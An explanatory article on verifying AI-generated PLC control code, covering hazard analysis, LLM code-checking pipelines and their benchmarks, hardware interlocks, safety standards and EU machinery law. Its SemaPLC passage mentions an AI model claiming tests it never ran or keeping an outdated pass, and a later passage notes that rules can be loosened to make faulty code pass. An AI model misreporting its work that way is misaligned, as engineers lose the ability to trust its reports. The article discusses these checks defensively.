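The chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant part by part and combines quantities such as flow, pressure and level with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, the team asks what could cause it, what harm would follow and what would prevent that harm. For the tank, part of the result might look like this:

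| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| More level | The valve closes too slowly | Water spills over the brim | The level stays below 2.00 metres |
| More pressure | The valve closes too fast | The feed pipe bursts | The pressure stays below the pipe's limit |
| No change in the level reading | The gauge sticks | The program never closes the valve | The valve closes if the reading stops rising during filling |
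| Reverse flow | The supply loses pressure while the inlet is under water | Tank water runs back into the supply | The valve closes when the supply pressure drops |

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from commands instead. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the plant. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the command that shuts the inlet valve, there are four possibilities:

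- The program does not give the command although the tank is nearly full.
- The program gives it while an upstream pump is running, and the pressure bursts the pipe.
- The command comes too late, as in tank B.
- The program withdraws the command before the valve has finished closing.

Finally, the analysts look for ways each of these could happen. The program might fail to shut the valve because the gauge has stuck or an operator has raised the set point. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, such as the overflow of tank B.

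Neither method can show that its list is complete. A team that has never come across a pressure surge may see a fast valve only as protection against overflow.

### A stuck gauge passes every check

Suppose the team overlooked the third row of the table. In tank A, the gauge sticks at 1.20 metres while the valve is open. The program keeps reading 1.20, and the water reaches the brim 40 seconds later. The same program could have passed every kind of check beforehand:

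- The compiler and the scanner find nothing wrong with the text, and a sanitiser finds no invalid memory access.
- A model checker considers every sequence of readings, including one that stays at 1.20 forever. The program still obeys the output rule that the valve must be off whenever the reading is at least 1.80.
- A proof that uses a plant model normally assumes that the reading equals the water level, so the gauge in the model cannot stick.
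- The gauge in a simulated tank works perfectly unless a tester makes it fail.

The rule that the water must stay below 2.00 metres does not help here, because the models contain no stuck gauge that could lead to a violation.

Once somebody has listed a stuck gauge as a danger, the program can guard against it, for example by closing the valve if the reading has risen by less than 10 centimetres over the last ten seconds of filling. At full inflow, tank A rises 20 centimetres in that time, so the program detects a stuck gauge after about five seconds. Even if the gauge sticks just below 1.80 metres, the water peaks at about 1.95 metres. Tank B rises a metre in ten seconds, so the program would take nine seconds to detect the fault, which is too late if the tank is already half full. This rule, too, needs a number that comes from the plant.

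### Four pipelines that write and check code

Several research groups have connected language models to checking tools in a loop. The model writes a program, the tools check it, and the model uses the error messages to repair it. Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues built an early example, *LLM4PLC* (2024). Liu, Zeng and colleagues followed with *Agents4PLC* (2024), Yang, Wu and colleagues with *AutoPLC* (2024), and Tu, Wang and colleagues with *SemaPLC* (2026), which the robot maker KUKA has built into its engineering software. A pass means something different in each:

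| Pipeline | What it checks | Whose rules it uses | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | The code's grammar and compilation, and a formal model of the design | The AI model's, with guidance from a user | The code compiles and the design obeys the rules |
| Agents4PLC | The code itself, with a model checker | The user's, or the AI model's if the user gives none | The code obeys the rules for all inputs |
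| AutoPLC | Compilation in the vendor's own software | The compiler's | The code compiles |
| SemaPLC | A review of the code, compilation and test runs | A checklist by the developers, and test expectations by the AI model | The current version has passed all required checks |

LLM4PLC raised the rate of successful generation from 47 to 72 per cent, and experts' average rating of the code from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older models such as GPT-4 and Code Llama. Liu and colleagues objected that LLM4PLC's formal check covered only the design, so it would miss mistakes the AI model made when turning a correct design into code.

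Agents4PLC translates the finished code into a form that PLCverif, CERN's model checker, can check. Its best configuration passed 12 of the 23 tasks in its first benchmark, where people had checked the rules. In ordinary use, people may not supply rules, in which case a language model writes them from the user's request, industry standards and general safety requirements.

One of their examples is a program that should switch on an LED when one button is pressed and another is not. The program is a single line, `LED := PB1 AND NOT PB2`. The rule is that the LED must be on if `PB1` is TRUE and `PB2` is FALSE. The program obeys it, but so would a program that left the LED on all the time.

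Yang and colleagues focused on getting code to compile in Siemens' and Codesys' own software. AutoPLC succeeded on more than 90 per cent of tasks in each of three collections, while the same language model alone succeeded on 15 to 58 per cent. They did not formally verify the code for these collections because no formal rules were available and writing them would have taken too much effort. They ran test suites on 71 OSCAT tasks whose code compiled, and only 35 programs passed all their tests.

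Five specialists also rated samples of the code. The median safety score for programs that compiled was 5 out of 5. But one reviewer noticed that an interlock between forward and reverse rotation relied on the state of the buttons. Because the relays respond with a delay, the two directions could overlap on a real motor.

SemaPLC has the strictest record-keeping. It discards all earlier verdicts after any edit and compares each reported pass with the log of what the tools did. This prevents an AI model from claiming a test it never ran, or from keeping an old pass after changing the code. The test runs also found a mistake in a task based on a coking plant, where a setpoint had to be 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. The first program compiled, but it returned 2,500 when the test forced a low flow. The AI model then repaired the program.

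On a benchmark of 117 tasks, SemaPLC achieved an average "verified pass" rate of 72.6 per cent across seven language models, against 63.9 per cent for the best rival. A program earns a verified pass if it satisfies at least 80 per cent of a separate set of rules. A program checked against five rules can therefore break one and still pass, even if that rule prevents a collision. The pass rate also depends on what the model checker can handle. In a separate analysis, the checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 rules for programs with timers, which many interlocks need.

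PLC engineers audited the benchmark, which came from the Agents4PLC project, for Tu and colleagues. They found defects in the rules or other scoring criteria of 43 of the 117 tasks. After further review, the team had revised 53 tasks. The problems included wrong constants, contradictions and rules that were true whatever the program did.

### The same pipelines in a simulated plant

The *PLCWorld* team tested all four pipelines with GPT-5.5 on its simulated machines, and compared them with programs that GPT-5.5 wrote directly in one attempt. The results across all 473 cases, with violation rates calculated from the published counts, were:

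| Method | Task success (%) | Safety violation, among programs that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 61.1 | 19.2 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9 | 19.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9 | 18.0 |
| AutoPLC | 63.0 | 15.6 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4 | 19.1 |

No pipeline was consistently better than direct generation. AutoPLC did slightly better overall, but worse than GPT-5.5 alone on the hard motion tasks. The choice of tasks could explain all the differences in success between the pipelines and the single direct run. Compared with the average of three direct runs, Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did worse by more than the choice of tasks could explain.

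The test used adapted versions of the pipelines with fixed budgets, so the results may understate what the originals can do. The team removed the human feedback from LLM4PLC and had to reconstruct Agents4PLC from its paper. Formal checks had a limit of 120 seconds, and for Agents4PLC they timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks. LLM4PLC's formal check accepted only one design. The test is therefore better evidence of how often such checks finish than of what a finished check achieves.

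On the tasks where Agents4PLC did reach a verdict, 11 programs passed all their generated rules and succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated cases. Another 14 never passed because they broke at least one generated rule, yet they succeeded in 49 of 53 cases, practically the same rate. Neither group caused a safety violation. The two groups had different tasks, so the comparison is not clean, but it gives little reason to think the generated rules separated good programs from bad ones.

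SemaPLC's gains on its own benchmark, where GPT-5.5's verified-pass rate rose from 71.8 per cent without the pipeline's tools to 82.1 per cent with them, are compatible with these results. SemaPLC tests a program by forcing its inputs to chosen values and observing its outputs, without simulating how the machine would respond. These tests can show that a program computes the wrong setpoint, but they are much less likely to show that it waits for a signal the machine will never send.

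### A misreading shared by program and rule

One of Agents4PLC's 11 verified programs did exactly that. It failed in all three of its test conditions, which accounts for all the failures in that group. A gripper held a workpiece and had to release it onto a receiver. An input signal, here called `Received`, confirmed that the workpiece had arrived. The failure came about in five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready for the workpiece.
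2. It wrote a program that opened the gripper only when `Received` was TRUE.
3. It also wrote a rule that the gripper must not open before completion unless `Received` was TRUE.
4. The model checker allowed `Received` to be TRUE or FALSE at any time, because it had no model of the receiver. The program obeyed the rule in every case, so it passed.
5. In the simulated plant, `Received` could become TRUE only after the gripper had let go. The program waited for the signal, the signal depended on the release, and the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans.

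The model checker correctly found that the program obeyed the rule, but the program and the rule were both wrong about the same signal. In this pipeline, the AI model wrote the rules from the task description without seeing the program or its plan, so it did not copy the error from one to the other. It apparently misread the description twice in the same way. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline's code and test expectations can also share misinterpretations.

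The gripper did no harm by staying closed, but a similar mistake could flood the tank. Suppose an engineer asks for the valve to close at 90 per cent, but the gauge reports metres. An AI model that mistakes `Level` for a percentage writes `IF Level >= 90.0` into the program. It also writes the rule that the valve must be closed whenever `Level` is at least 90. A model checker proves that the program satisfies the rule, but the reading never gets near 90, so the valve never closes.

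How much a check against AI-written rules is worth depends on how often this happens:

```
chance of an undetected misreading = p × q
```

Here p is the chance that the program contains a misreading, and q is the chance that the rules contain the same one if the program does. If p and q are both 10 per cent, the check misses a misreading in 1 per cent of programs. If q is 80 per cent instead, it misses one in 8 per cent, so it achieves very little. Nobody appears to have measured q for controller code. It is probably low for random slips, such as a mistyped constant, so even AI-written rules should catch many of them, but it is probably high for misreadings caused by a misleading signal name or an ambiguous request.

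### When the rule exists but the AI gets it wrong

Building sites provide a test of what happens when the rules are already in writing. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, had three language models write 450 small Python programs for safety calculations, such as whether a scaffold can carry two workers. US safety regulations specify the limits. The results were:

- 85.3 per cent of the programs ran without an error.
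- 16.0 per cent contained basic error handling.
- 45.3 per cent of the programs that ran were silently wrong, meaning that they produced an answer from incorrect safety logic.

One program compared two workers' combined weight of 360 pounds with a plank's strength of 500 pounds and rated the plank safe. The regulations require the plank to support four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds. Another program approved entry into a 10-foot-deep trench without any protection against collapse.

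A third program gave the right answer for the wrong reason. It checked whether a guardrail was strong enough, using made-up values of 500 newtons for the rail's strength and 687 newtons for a worker's weight. It rejected the rail because the worker was too heavy for it. The regulations require 890 newtons regardless of the worker's weight, but the program would have approved the same rail for a light enough worker. A test with one heavy worker would have missed the error.

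The rates would probably differ for current models and for PLC code. Uddin used small, older models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and told them to fill in missing values, because the programs had to run without a user. Another language model judged the results from its own knowledge of the regulations. Two software developers checked a fifth of the programs and largely agreed with its judgements, but they were not safety specialists. The worked examples are more reliable, because Uddin checked them against the text of the regulations. They show that publishing a safety rule does not protect people if the AI model leaves out the factor of four.

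### Better sources of rules

The obvious remedy is for people to write the rules. In *A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers*, Salari, Enoiu and colleagues verified 13 units of an industrial brake-control system. A language model drafted the framework for the proofs, and the researchers then refined the rules and assumptions by hand, a division of work that others could copy. All 13 units passed, although for one the team verified an abstract model of the requirements instead of the code.

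When a proof failed during development, the researchers examined the counterexample and adjusted the rules or assumptions where they thought it necessary. This is often legitimate, because a first draft of a rule can be wrong, but it is also an easy way to make a faulty program pass. With AI-written code, it would be sensible to require a second person to approve every rule change, and to prevent the model that repairs the code from changing the rules.

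People can also write rules once and reuse them. SemaPLC's checklist includes questions about whether the program keeps regulating from a faulty sensor's readings and whether it can give two conflicting commands. The first question should lead a reviewer straight to the stuck gauge. But in SemaPLC the AI model answers the questions, so it can still get them wrong. For construction, Uddin proposes, but has not tested, a system in which experts program the safety formulas in advance and the language model only fills in the values. The software would not calculate a result if a value were missing.

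Safety rules can also come from the plant's own data. A mining tool searches the recordings for patterns that always hold. From a few hundred fillings of tank A, it might find that the level never exceeds 1.86 metres and that the reading always rises by at least 15 centimetres in ten seconds of filling. The second pattern would make a good check for a stuck gauge, even if no engineer had thought to write one.

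VetPLC, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues presented in *Towards Automated Safety Vetting of PLC Code in Real-World Plants* (2019), uses mining in a more limited way. It analyses the code to find which events trigger which others, and recordings to find how long the machines take between them. It combines the two into timed sequences of events, which it checks for safety violations. Measuring the equipment's timing instead of guessing it would help when a gripper or valve is slower than the programmer assumed.

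Patterns mined from a plant's recordings describe what usually happens, which may be neither safe nor necessary. If operators have overfilled a tank every week for a year, overfilling will look normal in the data. If they have never filled it above 1.50 metres, a tool may propose 1.50 metres as a limit and raise false alarms. A new plant has no recordings to mine. Engineers therefore have to decide which patterns should become safety rules.

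To reduce q, a separate model or team could write the rules, much as GSI wrote the requirements for the program that CERN verified. But separate authors can make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models trained on much the same text may share even more errors.

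A second model can also be a poor judge of safety. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* reports that structured prompts more than doubled the "safety compliance" scores of generated code. Language models and human experts gave these scores, so the improvement may not carry over to a real machine.

Fault-injection tests do not depend on anyone's reading of the request. A tester makes the simulated gauge stick, delays the valve or cuts a signal, and observes the plant. SemaPLC's benchmark includes such tests, with analogue inputs beyond their limits and on/off inputs reversed. With one of the language models, programs that ran gave wrong outputs under out-of-range inputs in 17.3 per cent of all checks, and in normal operation in 7.1 per cent. The gap may partly reflect the number of checks of each kind. The scoring left out alarm and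 fault outputs, which matter most when something breaks.

Fault injection works best with plant rules, which are usually short and easy for people to check. "The water stays below 2.00 metres" is hard to misread, and a single simulated run of tank A with the gauge stuck at 1.20 would violate it. Similarly, a rule that the workpiece must end up on the receiver doesn't involve the signal that GPT-5.5 misunderstood, and it would have exposed the gripper's error in the first simulation.

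The number of faults grows quickly with the size of the machine. With four possible faults per signal, a machine with 128 signals has 512 single faults, which a simulator can easily test. It also has about 130,000 pairs of faults on different signals, and each pair can occur at any moment in the machine's cycle. Testers cannot try them all, so they need a hazard analysis to identify which combinations are likely or dangerous enough to test first.

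## Safeguards that do not depend on the generated code being right

Many safety engineers object to relying on checks made before a control program is loaded, because neither tests nor hazard analysis can cover everything. They would put safety in a separate layer that prevents the harm whatever the program does. With such a layer, a tank would not overflow even if an AI model wrote a faulty filling program and every check missed the mistake. The hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 radiation machine gave this kind of protection.

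Changing the equipment can be better still. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or reduce risks by design before they add protective devices, and to rely on warnings only for the risks that remain. In tank B, a narrower inlet pipe that carried a fifth of the flow would slow the rise to 0.02 metres per second, the same as in tank A. The original program would then be safe, although each filling would take five times as long.

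### Interlocks and relief devices

A hard-wired interlock uses wiring instead of software to block an action. For the filling tank, an electrician could wire a float switch near the top into the circuit that holds the inlet valve open. The valve then opens only if the program's output is on and the switch is closed. When the water lifts the float, the switch breaks the circuit and a spring shuts the valve, even if the program has crashed with `InletValve` at TRUE. A broken wire or a power cut also shuts the valve.

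Engineers usually add a relay that keeps the circuit open until somebody resets it. Without the relay, the valve would reopen whenever the level dropped slightly, and the tank would keep refilling to the level of the switch without anyone noticing the faulty program.

Relief devices act directly on the water or gas. An overflow pipe near the top of a tank carries excess water away, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure exceeds a set limit. Neither needs a sensor or electricity. Both have to suit the plant. For example, an overflow pipe that carries less than the full inflow only delays the spill. The pipe also needs somewhere safe to discharge, which is much harder to arrange for petrol than for water.

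### Where the switch must sit in tank B

The float switch has to allow for the slow valve, just as the program does. If D is the delay in the switch and relay, r the rate of rise and C the valve's closing time, then:

```
highest safe position = 2.00 − r × (D + C/2)
```

With a half-second delay and the five-second valve, the highest safe position for the switch is 1.94 metres in tank A and 1.70 metres in tank B. If a technician copied tank A's switch position to tank B, the water would rise towards 2.24 metres and spill. The switch removes the need to trust the program, but whoever positions it still has to know how fast the tank fills.

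In tank B, the program signals the valve to close at 1.80 metres, so a switch at 1.70 metres would act first on every filling. The water would then stop right at the brim, so a careful engineer would mount the switch a little lower. To keep the switch for emergencies, the program's limit would also have to be below 1.44 metres, because the water can rise another 26 centimetres after the program reads its limit. With a separate emergency valve that closes in one second, the switch could be at 1.90 metres and the program's limit just under 1.64 metres, provided the pipe can withstand the pressure surge.

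The switch also has to work when the program fails, perhaps after years without being needed. The Buncefield fuel depot had an independent high-level switch as well as the gauge that stuck. The switch's test lever needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. Nobody had fitted the padlock, and the switch did not respond when the tank overfilled. Regular tests can find such faults, ideally by lifting the float and watching the valve close.

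### Safety controllers

A machine with many guards and emergency stops may need more logic than a few relays can provide. Its builders can use a safety controller, a PLC made for protective functions. In a typical design, two processors run the same safety program and compare their results. The controller also tests itself and switches its outputs off if it finds a discrepancy. An ordinary PLC runs production, while the safety controller can cut power to a motor or valve regardless of the ordinary PLC's commands.

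The two processors protect against hardware failures, but not against a mistake in the safety program. If somebody types 18.0 instead of 1.80, both processors compare the level with 18.0 and get the same result, so the mistake goes undetected.

### Handing control to a simpler program

An interlock usually stops the equipment, but the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, can keep it running. Most of the time, a complex program that is not fully trusted controls the plant. In every scan, a monitor checks whether a simple, thoroughly verified program could still keep the plant safe if it took over, and hands control to that program before the plant reaches a state where it could not.

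For tank B, the simple program only has to shut the valve. Even if the valve is fully open, the program can prevent an overflow if the monitor gives it control at 1.74 metres, the limit already worked out for this tank. Below that level, the generated program can open and close the valve in any pattern. A monitor that also measured the valve's position could let the water rise further, because a half-closed valve lets in only a quarter as much water before it shuts. In general, a monitor with a more exact model of the plant has to intervene less often.

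Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example of this principle. Its normal flight controller uses sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747.

The generated program must be unable to interfere with the monitor. If they share memory, a write outside an array could change the monitor's value of 1.74 to a larger number. If they share a processor, an endless loop could prevent the monitor from running. Engineers therefore need separate hardware, or an operating system that enforces limits on memory and processor time. Checks for runtime faults are still useful because such faults can get past weak separation.

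### Weaknesses of a separate layer

An AI model may also write the safety controller's program, and that program could be wrong too, but it is easier to check because it can be shorter. For the tank, it can be a single line that allows the valve to open only while the switch is closed. A model checker can prove that the program follows this rule for every input, and an engineer can test the whole function by hand. Neither the proof nor a test with a dry tank would show that the switch is too high for tank B.

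Some plants have no safe stopped state. A drone falls if a safety device cuts the power to its motors, and some chemical reactions overheat if the cooling pump stops. Simplex can help, but the backup program has to fly the drone or cool the reaction, and that program may be hard to verify.

A shared part can make both layers fail at once, as at Buncefield, where the high-level alarm relied on the gauge that had stuck. Suppose the program and the float switch use the same inlet valve, and the valve jams open once in 50 years. The tank then overflows once in 50 years, however reliable the switch is. A second valve would help unless the same dirt or corrosion jams both. According to the IEC, the next edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, adds requirements on such common-cause failures.

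False trips are another problem. If a switch often stops production for no reason, operators may be tempted to bypass it, which leaves the plant unprotected. One remedy is to install three switches and shut the valve when any two respond, so one false signal does not stop the plant. This arrangement can also be more reliable than a single switch in an emergency. If each switch has a 1 per cent chance of failing and failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03 per cent.

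### Safety integrity levels in numbers

Functional-safety standards state how reliable a protective function has to be. IEC 61508 applies across industries, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Both use four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
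|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

According to GIT Sicherheit's *Creation of Safety-Related Application Software*, machine builders often prefer ISO 13849-1, which has performance levels from a to e, with e for the highest risks. These levels also correspond to ranges of dangerous failures per hour.

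Suppose the tank's float switch and emergency valve develop a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and a technician tests them every year. A fault then lasts about half a year before the technician finds it, so the chance that the safeguard fails when needed is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is in the range for SIL 2. If the control program overfills the tank once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 2,000 years.

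The quality of the control program still matters. If a bad program overfills the tank every month, the hidden fault will usually lead to an overflow before the next test. The tank would then overflow about once in 100 years, 20 times as often as with the better program.

### Whether a generated program can earn a level

A SIL describes a complete safety function, including the sensor, the controller and the valve, so neither program code nor a tool that checks it can have one by itself. *IEC 61508 Annex-A mapping (positioning, not certification)*, from the maker of the Structured Text scanner plc-st-review, states that "SIL claims attach to systems and processes, not tools".

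IEC 61508 prescribes how engineers should develop and verify software, with stricter methods for higher safety integrity levels (SILs). It does not require them to estimate how often the software will fail, because software does not wear out like a valve. The coming edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the "systematic capability" that its development process achieves.

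Testing alone would rarely be enough. SIL 3 in continuous use requires fewer than 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures per hour. By the 3/n rule for clean test runs, showing this would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. For a function that is seldom needed, 3,000 emergencies handled without a failure would be enough for SIL 3. A simulator could run these overnight, but the result would hold only if the simulated emergencies resembled real ones.

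Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 properties that safety software should have under IEC 61508, including correctness, predictability, fault tolerance and understandability. Over 200 requirements in the standard contribute to them. The article leaves open whether AI-written software can still show these properties.

The list doesn't exclude such software outright, but engineers would have to produce the evidence themselves, starting with written requirements and a record of which test covers which requirement. This could use up much of the time the AI saved.

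Some of that evidence has to come from people sufficiently independent of whoever wrote the program. The IEC (2026) lists independence in software verification and validation among the requirements of its machinery standard, IEC 62061. A second language model would be a doubtful substitute for an independent reviewer, because it might make the same misreadings as the first.

IEC 61511 lets engineers claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protective function in an ordinary control system. This limit applies even if the program has been proved correct, so a plant that needs to reduce a risk by a factor of 500 still needs a safeguard separate from the filling program.

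### What the standards say about AI tools

The published edition of IEC 61508's software part dates from 2010, long before language models wrote controller code. It warns against AI for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above, but this concerns AI in the running system. Its rules for development tools are more relevant. The IEC (2010) sets requirements for design tools, compilers and testing tools, and the standard sorts such tools into three classes:

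- T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the executable program.
- T2 tools, such as scanners, can miss an error but cannot introduce one.
- T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the executable program.

A language model that writes source code appears to belong in T3. Engineers must assess how a T3 tool could fail, and need evidence that it meets its specification or that they can control its failures. Engineers can do this for a traditional generator that turns a table of causes and effects into a ladder diagram, because the same table always produces the same diagram. A language model has no specification that defines the right program for every request. The practical alternative is to treat its output like an engineer's first draft and verify all of it.

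Vendors already combine AI with certified tools. Computer & Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* describes a product from Neuron Automation as a T3-certified development environment with AI support up to SIL 3. The certification covers the environment, so it does not prove that every program the AI suggests is suitable for SIL 3.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on the software part closed on November 13, 2026, and the IEC (2026) lists a new annex on offline support tools among the changes. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* covers software "used to develop a safety-related system" and three classes of AI-related software technology.

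For more detail, the draft refers to ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) and its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Both cover the use of AI to develop safety functions and the use of conventional safeguards for AI-controlled equipment. According to BSI, the successor will also cover AI that verifies safety functions. It is intended to give guidance, not to certify tools, and the part containing worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

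### Official guidance and EU law

On December 3, 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published voluntary joint guidance, part of which covers AI that actively updates control logic. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or similar triggers that bring in a person. They also want AI-enabled processes to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that people remain responsible for functional safety.

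The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, requires that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". The requirement concerns the result, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a dangerous program by saying that an AI model wrote it. If the state of the art makes the goal unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

The Regulation's list of safety components includes software that ensures safety functions, along with logic units, relief devices and emergency stops. The Regulation sets a special assessment procedure for safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". An AI-written PLC program does not change itself after loading, so it does not seem to fall into that category. The machine must still identify its safety software and keep a log of uploaded versions for five years, which would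 help investigators find out which version was running during an accident.

Changing a program later can also have legal consequences. A digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain further protective measures. A factory that lets an AI model rewrite a press's program could therefore make a substantial modification without physically changing the press.

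*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, amended the EU's rules on AI in machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, through further legislation due to apply by August 2, 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning, because workers can die if AI that protects them fails. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, but concedes that the outcome depends on legislation nobody has yet written. The dispute is about AI that performs a safety function in the machine, and has less bearing on a fixed program that an AI model wrote beforehand.

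### Where engineers would allow AI-written code

Vendors tend to rely on approved building blocks. Schneider Electric says that up to 80 per cent of a machine's application code stays the same from project to project, so an AI model can take much of a new program from tested libraries. CODESYS gives models access to the user's installed libraries and the compiler's error messages, which should stop them from calling functions that do not exist. But a tested block for filling tanks would still need a level at which to close the valve, and that level is part of what changes between projects.

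Other engineers would treat AI-written code like any other code. Armenta recommends the usual design reviews and acceptance tests at the factory and on site. Site tests can reveal hazards that most checks miss before the code is loaded. For example, a supervised trial filling of tank B would reveal the overflow. However, site tests cannot cover every rare fault, and reviewers may struggle to keep up. The blog PLC SCADA Academy (2026) points out that faster generation gives people more logic to judge.

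The most cautious position is to keep AI out of safety functions. The agencies' warning against letting language models make safety decisions supports this position, although it does not expressly forbid AI-written safety code. PLC SCADA Academy suggests starting with documentation and test cases, then moving to functions unrelated to safety, with a written list of prohibited tasks. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* raises significant safety concerns about AI-generated functions in safety-critical systems, but also presents an AI assistant for safety engineers. A ban on AI-written safety code would still allow an AI model to help look for hazards.

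Such a ban is sensible for the last line of defence, where the code is usually short and an engineer can write it quickly. To apply it, engineers must know which programs are the last line of defence. The filling program for tank A is ordinary production code if the tank has a working float switch and its own emergency valve. If the tank has neither, the same three lines are all that prevents an overflow, and the ban should cover them.
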